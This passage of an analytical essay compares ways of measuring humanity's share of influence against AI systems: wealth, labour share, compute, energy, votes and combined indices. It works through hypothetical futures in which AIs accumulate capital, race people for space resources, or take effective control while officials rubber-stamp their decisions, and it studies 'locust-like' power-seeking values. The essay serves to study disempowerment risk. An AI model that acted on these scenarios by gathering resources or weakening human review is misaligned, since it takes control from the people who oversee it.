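The robot economy counts as a loss only if influence is measured by the labour share. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguished between supplying labour and supplying the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, but the parents' values direct it. In the robot economy, AI supplies all the labour and people supply all the values. The labour share depends only on who does the work, so it leaves out whose values direct it. Carlsmith expects people to become uncompetitive at almost every kind of work, but he doesn't think this alone would make human values uncompetitive.

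The fall in the labour share still matters, especially to people who own no machines. They have no income unless somebody gives them money, and they cannot strike.

With the thrifty AIs, people have lost half of their wealth share, a fifth of their income share and none of their labour share. Out of every $100 of income, they receive $60 in wages and $20 of the $40 that goes to owners. The labour share hasn't changed because wages don't depend on who owns the company. People also keep all the votes, because nobody can legally sell one. They have lost some control, since AI systems decide how to use half the capital, but voters could still tax or regulate it. Arbel and colleagues rely on this kind of political remedy.

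*3 stages of competition for the long term future* shows how a small early investment in space could be decisive even though it barely changes any measure of what people hold on Earth. If someone spends $500 million on energy collectors that help to build more collectors, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years. A rival that starts then would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. People have roughly $560 trillion, so they could easily afford this, but making and launching that much equipment might take too long. Measuring energy use would not reveal the danger either until the collectors had multiplied.

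This future may be unlikely. One commenter on the essay argued that anyone who could build self-expanding industry in space could also build it on Earth, so rivals would already be racing and would not let a one-year gap open. Another doubted that anyone could hide such a project. The essay gives only about a 20% chance that someone could hide it, and not for long. But even an unlikely case shows that a 99.9999% share of wealth does not guarantee a large share of the future.

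In the rubber-stamp world, people dispute what control means. Suppose officials sign 1,000 decisions without reading them, and would have rejected 50 if they had. People signed 100% of the decisions and got what they wanted in 95%, but their review changed none. If they could start reading again tomorrow, they would still have the power to change the other 50. But if they no longer understood the decisions well enough to find those 50, their right to refuse would be of little use.

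*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people could keep formal authority but lose effective influence and permanently lose any realistic means of getting it back.

### Where the conflicts come from

Some of these conflicts arise because people have not agreed on a rule. The rubber-stamp world's wealth is 100% human if it belongs to its legal owners, but may be 0% human if it belongs to whoever decides how to use it. In the head start in space, people keep their share of energy if the total includes only energy in use, but lose it if the total also includes the Sun's energy, credited to whoever could reach it first. With the thrifty AIs, people have 51% of the share they started with, but 95% of the share they had a year ago. Two observers could agree on every fact in these cases and still report different shares until they agreed on who counts as the holder, what the total includes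 and which date to compare against.

Price changes can also make the measures disagree. If the thrifty AIs own the world's chips and people own its land, a fall in chip prices raises people's share of wealth but leaves their share of computing power at zero.

Some measures still disagree even when everyone uses the same rules and prices, because money, chips, energy and votes can't all be exchanged freely at steady rates. If they could, being short of one would hardly matter, since people could buy more of it. But the thrifty AIs cannot buy votes, and people cannot buy back the four years they lost in space. People's share of wealth therefore understates their power over the law and overstates their prospects in space.

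The measures conflict most abruptly at thresholds, where having slightly more of something wins everything. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two groups with the same technology that start from the same place at the same time. The group with more resources can send a faster probe of the same mass to every destination its rival chooses. If both sides can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources arrives first everywhere, so 51% of the resources is enough to get 100% of the destinations.

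This is why the thrifty AIs are close to winning the energy in space. They own just under half of all wealth after 48 years, and 52% a year later. If wealth determined each side's launch resources, and each side acted as one group, people would lose the race for space in a year when their share of wealth fell by about two percentage points.

A group with most of the resources can still lose to a smaller group that plans better. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes directly to a destination 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. The smaller group's slower probes would take 361 years. But if it first spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources from nearby systems, it can launch faster probes that overtake the larger group's and arrive in as little as 214 years. Sandberg calls the larger group's decision to go directly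 a major strategic mistake, since it could have claimed the nearby systems itself.

### Why the units agree today

People now have close to 100% of wealth, compute, commercial energy and votes, so all four measures give humanity almost all the influence. The results match because AI systems own almost nothing. The same measures already give different results when we compare groups of people. For example, the United States has over a third of the personal wealth that UBS counts, but one of 193 votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Today's matching results for humanity are therefore weak evidence that the measures would still match if AI systems held a lot.

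A more substantial reason the measures agree is that chip factories, power plants and armies all need people, so anyone who wants more of one resource has to pay or persuade people who control others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that people who lose economic leverage also lose political and social influence, and that concentrated wealth could turn into concentrated political power. If so, a large loss on one measure would eventually appear on the others.

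AI could weaken this connection by doing the work that now requires people. An AI system that can build its own power plants needs neither workers nor customers, so the energy it uses could grow for years without much change in wages or market wealth. If laws let AI systems own property but not vote, humanity's share of wealth could fall while its share of votes stayed the same. People could also keep their energy, wealth and votes but lose control over how they are used by delegating those decisions to AI.

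How soon this happens depends on how quickly AI improves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that theories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stalled while people were still essential to most industries, the units might stay close together for a long time.

### What a combined index hides

Suppose people have 100% of one unit and 5% of another, and AI systems have the other 95% of the second. There are several ways to combine people's two shares, and averaging them may look like a fair compromise.

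| Method | Human index | AI index |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the shares and divide by two) | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Geometric mean (square root of their product) | 22% | 0% |
| Minimum (the lower share) | 5% | 0% |

Depending on the method, people have kept most of their influence or hardly any. Only the arithmetic results add up to 100%, so the results of the other two methods are not shares.

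All three methods are cases of one formula for combining *n* shares *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

index = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1, the index is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero, and the minimum as *p* becomes more and more negative. At *p* = −1, the index is 9.5%. Choosing *p* means deciding how far plenty of one resource makes up for a shortage of another. Heitzig and Potham face a similar choice when they combine power across people and over time. They can appeal to principles such as equal treatment of persons, but no comparable principle determines how many votes make up for a lost power plant.

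The result also depends on which units the index includes. Splitting the unit in which people have 100% into two, such as votes and offices, raises the arithmetic mean from 52.5% to 68% and the geometric mean from 22% to 37%, even though nobody has gained any influence.

An arithmetic mean of the measures can hide the total loss of one kind of influence. If people's share of wealth rises from 95% to 100% while their share of control falls from 5% to zero, the mean stays at 50%. The geometric mean would fall to zero, which seems a better description. But it would also be zero in the robot economy, where people own and direct everything, because the labour share is zero.

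### Choosing among the measures

By Christiano's argument, the best unit is the one that comes closest to meeting the symmetry condition, which is that equal amounts give equal prospects. Dollars might meet it in the case of the thrifty AIs, at least until one side was large enough to win the race for space. They fail it in the head-start case, where $500 million spent early does as much as $40 billion spent four years later. The best unit may also change over time, from money to compute and later to energy.

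There may be no best unit. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness has a single metric, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. A shark, for instance, beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If AI systems, companies and governments compete like this, no single number for each of them can predict every winner, because a number that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

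Another approach is to choose the unit that suits the question. Someone asking whether people can live comfortably needs to know the amount of income people have. Someone asking whether people could reverse a policy needs a measure of control, and someone interested in distant galaxies needs to know who could reach them first. This resolves most of the conflicts in the table, because different rows answer different questions.

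When the measures disagree, people can choose the question that gives the answer they want. Robot owners could cite wealth to argue that humanity kept its share, while a trade union could cite the labour share to argue that it didn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests to include is partly a normative judgment. Announcing the question before anyone measures the answer would still require that judgment, but would make the judgment harder to change afterwards.

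Reporting a range avoids having to choose between measures, but for the rubber-stamp world the range would run from 0% to 100%, and a government could learn almost nothing from it. Adding more measures can widen a range but never narrow it. A range is more useful if it comes with the reason for each end, such as "100% by legal title, 0% if nobody can refuse".

A warning based on the lowest share would go off in all four futures, but only if the list of measures included the right one. To catch the head start in space, someone would have to notice the collectors and judge who was ahead. A very long list would cause constant false alarms. People's share of the world's arithmetic, for example, has been close to zero for decades, and they have not lost control as a result.

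The lowest share therefore works best as a reason to investigate. People would agree on a short list of shares in advance and compare each with its own baseline. In the robot economy, investigators would find that owners could still redirect the machines, and could then turn to the people who owned none. An unnecessary investigation does far less harm than missing a permanent loss. The final verdict is better based on the unit that suits the question, because the lowest share may have little to do with what people wanted to protect.

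### When values decide who wins

All these rules compare what people and AI systems hold. But two parties with equal holdings can have unequal prospects because they want different things.

Wei Dai describes a game between two players, A and B, in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Each player values their own victory at 3 and mutual destruction at 0. B values A's victory at 0, but A values B's victory at 2. Each player in turn can surrender, pass or press a button that gives that player a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. If both pass, a coin toss decides the winner.

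A goes first. If A passes, B will press, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 to B and the coin toss is worth only 1.5. For A, passing is therefore worth 1.2, pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. If B went first, B would press immediately. Both players have the same button, but A never wins in either order because A cares more about avoiding destruction.

Taylor's theorem does not cover this game, because the total reward is not fixed. In the discussion, Ryan Greenblatt replied that if people solved alignment, competition for long-run resources would be mostly unit-sum. He also expected the parties to negotiate. Wei Dai answered that negotiation is easy in his game too, and that the more cautious player still loses.

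Carlsmith's talk describes a harder case, in which some agents have "locust-like" values and want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to build a civilisation in that galaxy could not copy this strategy without destroying it. Even a paperclip maximiser would want to keep the galaxy, and could agree with people not to waste resources in a race. Locusts would have no reason to agree, because they want to burn the resources.

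A toy model from the same discussion as the button game illustrates the problem. Two players each own half a galaxy and can burn any part of it to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what they burned. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each burns a quarter of a galaxy. The other two rows below show what happens if people face a locust that burns everything it has.

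| What people do | People burn | Rival burns | People's share of the second galaxy | People end with | Rival ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete with a rival like themselves | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Keep as much as they can against a locust | 0.21 | 0.50 | 29% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Copy the locust | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

People and the locust start with equal amounts of matter and energy, and could have equal wealth, chips and votes. Measuring their holdings in any unit would not reveal the locust's advantage, which comes from its willingness to burn everything. People can keep their 50% share by copying the locust, but they then end up with less than if they had let their share fall to 45%.

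It is uncertain whether burning more wins more. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) argues that if settlers vary enough in what they want and nobody enforces property rights in unsettled places, the frontier will eventually belong to whoever travels fastest. On average, only one of the probes from each settlement would survive to found another settlement. But this selection needs many generations of settlers, and Sandberg points out that long flights directly to distant galaxies would allow only a few.

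Sandberg also calculates that very fast expansion would use little fuel compared with the resources it would reach. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel, so burning more fuel eventually brings little benefit. This supports Greenblatt's guess that competitors would burn only a small fraction of their resources. Wei Dai replies that they could use the rest to build more ships, including warships. Sandberg similarly notes that rivals already at the speed limit might launch extra probes for more chances to win.

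*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* reports another reply, which is that agents with other values could also settle space first and pursue those values later. This works if settling quickly leaves most resources intact, but it doesn't help people who would have to use up the resources they wanted for later.

Locusts would also have to take territory from its defenders. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so expects unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. Sandberg assumes that settlers can protect their claims by threatening to destroy the resources before an invader gets them, but he makes an exception for invaders with other goals. Locusts might fall under this exception, since they may not mind if the settlers burn the resources instead.

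Carlsmith admits that he chose the locusts to make competition as hard as possible, and that real competition might never produce them. He worries more generally that agents could gain an advantage by valuing power for its own sake, which would also favour values that are only partly locust-like. He tentatively suggests stopping such agents from arising or becoming powerful. People would need to keep enough control to limit competition over very long periods, and he warns that the same control could lead to tyranny or stagnation.
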